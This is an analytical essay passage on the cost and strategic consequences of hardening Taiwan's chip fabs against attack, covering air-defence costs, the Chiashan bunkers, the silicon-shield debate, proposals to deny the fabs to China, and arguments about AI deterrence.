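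**Air defence.** The Patriot system's PAC-3 MSE interceptor costs about $5.3 million, according to The War Zone, which cites the US Army's proposed budget for 2027. In the same budget, the Army requests 2,798 interceptors for $12.2 billion, or about $4.4 million each, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors*. The two figures may differ in what they include. If two interceptors were fired at each incoming missile and every pair worked, $5 billion would buy enough to stop perhaps 470 to 570 ballistic missiles. This excludes launchers and radars, and a complete Patriot battery costs more than $1 billion.

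The defender would spend $9 million to $11 million to stop a missile that Shugart estimates costs about $20 million. That favors the defender, but spending as much to stop each drone would be ruinous. The US Army is looking for an interceptor that costs less than $1 million, mainly for use against cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Unlike a shelter, a battery near Tainan would also cover the port and the power stations.

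Taiwan could pour concrete without anyone else's approval, but it can't just order more Patriots. The American government approved $11 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025, but a further package of about $14 billion has stalled, and Trump has called it a good "bargaining chip" with China, according to *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026). The manufacturer is also short of capacity. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year contract worth up to $58.62 billion and expects to triple production by the end of 2030.

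Taiwan is also developing its own interceptor, Strong Bow, to stop ballistic missiles at heights of up to 70 kilometres. The air force has budgeted NT$36 billion (about $1.1 billion) for it from 2026 to 2032, with deliveries from 2028, according to *空軍強弓飛彈預算公開 360億構建中層防空火網* on the United Daily News site. The number of missiles is secret, but earlier in 2026 the Taiwanese journalist 羅, in *攔截高度達70公里 「台灣之盾」強弓飛彈啟動量產前準備*, reported an official's estimate of two systems and at least 128 missiles for about the same money. That is about $9 million per missile, including radars and vehicles. The whole programme costs less than a quarter of the price of one fab's building.

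The shelter's price is easier to judge against Taiwan's other military spending. In September 2026 the cabinet proposed an extra NT$145.7 billion ($4.6 billion) for defence, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan proposes extra $4.6 billion in defence spending for 2026* (2026). It would pay for Strong Bow, more than 600 surveillance drones, over 40,000 attack drones and the first 100 or so explosive boats. Parliament passed it without cuts on 20 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *追加預算三讀6,076億元一毛未刪 行政院：卓榮泰表達感謝* (2026). A defence minister would be unlikely to choose a shelter for one of TSMC's buildings over all of this equipment.

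Sheltering ten fabs would cost $50 billion. Taiwan's entire defence budget for 2027 is NT$1.12 trillion ($35.2 billion), according to Aviation Week's *Taiwan Finalizes Defense Budget Above 3% Of GDP* (2026). TSMC's capital budget is nearly twice that, so if anyone in Taiwan pays for buried fabs, it will have to be the company.

At $30,000 a wafer, $5 billion would buy a stockpile of about 167,000 2-nanometre wafers. That would cover eight months of the fab's output, but replacing the fab would take three to five years. If the stockpile lost a third of its value each year as the chips went out of date, the owner would lose about $1.7 billion a year on top of $0.5 billion in financing, nearly four times the yearly cost of the shelter. In 2026 there were also no spare wafers to store, because TSMC could sell everything it made.

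Stockpiles make much more sense for old, cheap chips. During the pandemic shortages, executives told Kim about billion-dollar cruise ships that nobody could finish because $2,000 worth of accessory chips were missing. Such chips stay useful for many years, so a company could keep several years' supply at very little cost. Memory also suits stockpiling because its makers follow common standards and a buyer can swap one maker's chips for another's, whereas a leading-edge processor works only in the product it was designed for.

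### Chiashan

Taiwan does put things underground when it considers them valuable enough. Chiashan air base, in Hualien on the east coast, has aircraft shelters and ammunition stores inside the central mountain range to protect fighters from a first missile strike. They were built between the mid-1980s and early 1990s to withstand bombs and strong earthquakes. The base can reportedly hold about 250 of the air force's 300 fighters, according to Infobae's *Taiwán invertirá más de 110 millones de dólares en la renovación* (2026).

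The air force plans to spend NT$3.57 billion, or US$112.5 million, on the base's ageing systems between 2027 and 2031 (Focus Taiwan, *Air Force to spend US$112.5 million on aging underground bunkers*, 2026). The work covers ten systems, including emergency power, ventilation, fire protection, lifts and safety doors, and adds protection against electromagnetic pulses and chemical, biological and nuclear contamination. Spread over 250 aircraft, it costs about US$450,000 per aircraft.

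A buried fab would need the same systems on a far larger scale, because it would have to keep operating inside. The air force only needs the caves to keep aircraft intact until they can take off, and a parked aircraft gives off no heat and tolerates dust.

The equipment in an underground site also ages. Chiashan's systems have run for more than 30 years, and some of their manufacturers have stopped production or left the business, according to 聯合新聞網's *佳山洞庫系統使用逾30年 空軍編35.7億提升10大性能*. Patents and exclusive dealerships make other parts hard to maintain. A fab would go through ten or more generations of chipmaking in the same time.

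The air force is also buying 26 hardened shelters for NT$6.88 billion, or about $8 million each. Of these, 22 are for Chiashan and four are for Shizishan, another base with caves. The total is nearly twice what the air force is spending on the mountain. It finds cheap, separate shelters worth adding even though it already has a cave for most of its fighters.

Nobody seems to have drawn up a comparable budget for a fab. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives hardening one paragraph and rejects it on cost. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, examined four ways for Taiwan to protect its chip industry if China invaded: destroying the fabs, sabotaging the machines, evacuating key staff, and relying on sanctions and international law. They did not include strengthening the buildings, perhaps because three of the four options are meant to keep China from using the fabs.

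### The silicon shield

Some people in Taiwan see the island's chip industry as a "silicon shield" and a reason to keep production there. They argue that China will hesitate to attack an island whose chips it needs, and that the United States will defend it for the same reason. When TSMC raised its American investment pledge in 2025, the opposition Kuomintang accused President Lai Ching-te of letting a foreign government weaken the shield. The cabinet responded to the 2026 pledge by promising to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan also rejected an American proposal to split chip production equally. Wu told AFP that the best way to reduce the risk was to "prevent the war", not to move fabs abroad.

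The silicon shield depends on the fabs being in Taiwan and on a war being likely to stop them. Moving production to Arizona weakens the shield by taking fabs out of Taiwan. A buried fab in Taiwan weakens it only slightly. China and America could both expect some chip production to survive a missile attack, but burying a fab does little to protect it against a blockade or an invading army. For a government that believes in the shield, a buried fab in Taiwan is therefore better than another fab in Arizona.

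Others doubt that the shield does much to deter China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. If so, protecting the fabs would neither weaken nor strengthen deterrence.

### Destroying the fabs to deny them to China

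In a 2021 paper for the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that the United States and Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants, so that China would gain nothing by seizing the island and would find it expensive to hold. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later took up the idea and compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940 to keep it from the Germans.

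The Council on Foreign Relations article rejects threatening to destroy Taiwan's fabs because the threat would not deter a government that had already accepted the economic cost of war. It argues that the threat has also given Chinese state media a story about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", which could make Taiwanese people less willing to fight. The article considers the threat unnecessary as well, because fabs need constant support from American and allied toolmakers, and Washington could order those companies to stop providing it.

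Yadav and Reason also find the threat to destroy the fabs hard to believe, because Taiwan would be wrecking its own economy and China could tell the world that it had tried to save the industry. They think sabotage is more credible. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, said in 2022 that even if China got hold of the golden hen, it would not be able to lay golden eggs. Yadav and Reason express less confidence in relying on outside pressure than the Council on Foreign Relations article does, because they doubt that governments could keep up sanctions that hurt their own economies.

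Hardening a fab would interfere with the plan to bomb it if China captured it, because a roof that stops Chinese missiles also stops American ones. If the United States had paid for shelters in Taiwan, it might need bunker-busting bombs to destroy them. Sabotage from inside and remote shutdown work equally well whether or not a fab is hardened. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable the lithography machines it had sold to TSMC. An ally worried about capture could make this kind of remote shutdown a condition of helping to pay for the hardening.

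### Exposed fabs and control of AI

The other argument for leaving fabs exposed concerns artificial intelligence. In his essay, Branwen claims that some routes to powerful AI, especially simulating a whole human brain, need enormous computing power. Governments that wanted to delay such AI could therefore regulate the fabs. If chipmakers responded by spreading production across small plants, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow anyway. He also thought that the owners of a large fab could not hide it or protect it if governments used force.

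Branwen put the chance of anyone bombing a fab for this reason at practically zero, because the United States had declined to attack the Soviet nuclear programme when the case for doing so was much stronger. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had earlier proposed banning faster chips, but has since changed his mind about whether such a ban could work.

Protection looks cheaper than Branwen thought, which weakens his argument. A state with a suitable mountain might shelter a fab from most countries' weapons, though not from American bunker-busters, for 10 to 30 percent more than the usual cost. Governments could still slow a chipmaker in other ways. Since 2022 the United States has held back China's chip industry by restricting exports of tools and chips, which a shelter would not prevent.

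A newer argument treats vulnerability to attack as part of deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" and was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back.

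The targets here are data centres, and fabs matter less. Destroying a fab would not disable any chip already in use, and its last wafers would still be on their way to customers for weeks. A protected fab would matter over a longer period, because a country could use it to replace chips lost in an attack on its data centres within a year or so, instead of perhaps three to five years. The country would also need a protected packaging plant. Digging the shelter would take years and show up in satellite pictures, so a rival that took the threat seriously would have an incentive to strike before it was finished.

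Critics doubted that the system would be stable even with everything in the open. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, argued in 2025 that a government would struggle to tell how close a rival was to a dangerous breakthrough, or to be confident that sabotage would stop it. Three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, also questioned the system's stability. If the critics are right, leaving fabs exposed adds little safety, and there is less reason to object to shelters. But the argument made by Hendrycks and his co-authors implies that a government that buries its fabs would become harder to deter, and should expect its rivals to treat the work as a warning.

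### Why owners might not buy protection

Protecting fabs may be a good investment even though the people with the most money and the most to lose have not done it. In the break-even model, doubling the cost of a Taiwanese fab's building to protect it pays if the yearly chance of an attack is above 2.3 percent. TSMC's managers may believe the chance is lower. They have access to better advice than most, but they are not neutral, because the company's value depends on Taiwan staying at peace.

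The decision to keep building in Taiwan does not show that the risk of attack is too low to justify shelters, because a new fab could be a sensible investment at a level of risk where a shelter for it would be too. The 20,000-wafer fab would earn about $4.2 billion a year. After a 10 percent return on its $25 billion price, $1.7 billion would be left, enough to cover the expected loss from a 3.4 percent annual chance of an attack costing $50 billion.

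Managers also plan over shorter periods than a building lasts. A shelter's cost reduces the next quarter's margin, while any benefit is spread over 20 years. In 2026, any money or engineers that TSMC put into protection would also have delayed chips that customers were waiting for.

Like chip buyers, TSMC and Taiwan's government can hope that someone else will pay for protection. TSMC can expect governments to defend its fabs because they need the chips, and Taiwan's government can expect American help. Each of them could therefore think a shelter is worth the money and still not build one.

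Experience of an attack may matter more than any of this. Branwen predicted that the first successful attack on a fab's electricity supply would make other fab owners build their own power plants at once. Ukraine began enclosing its transformers only after the bombing had started.
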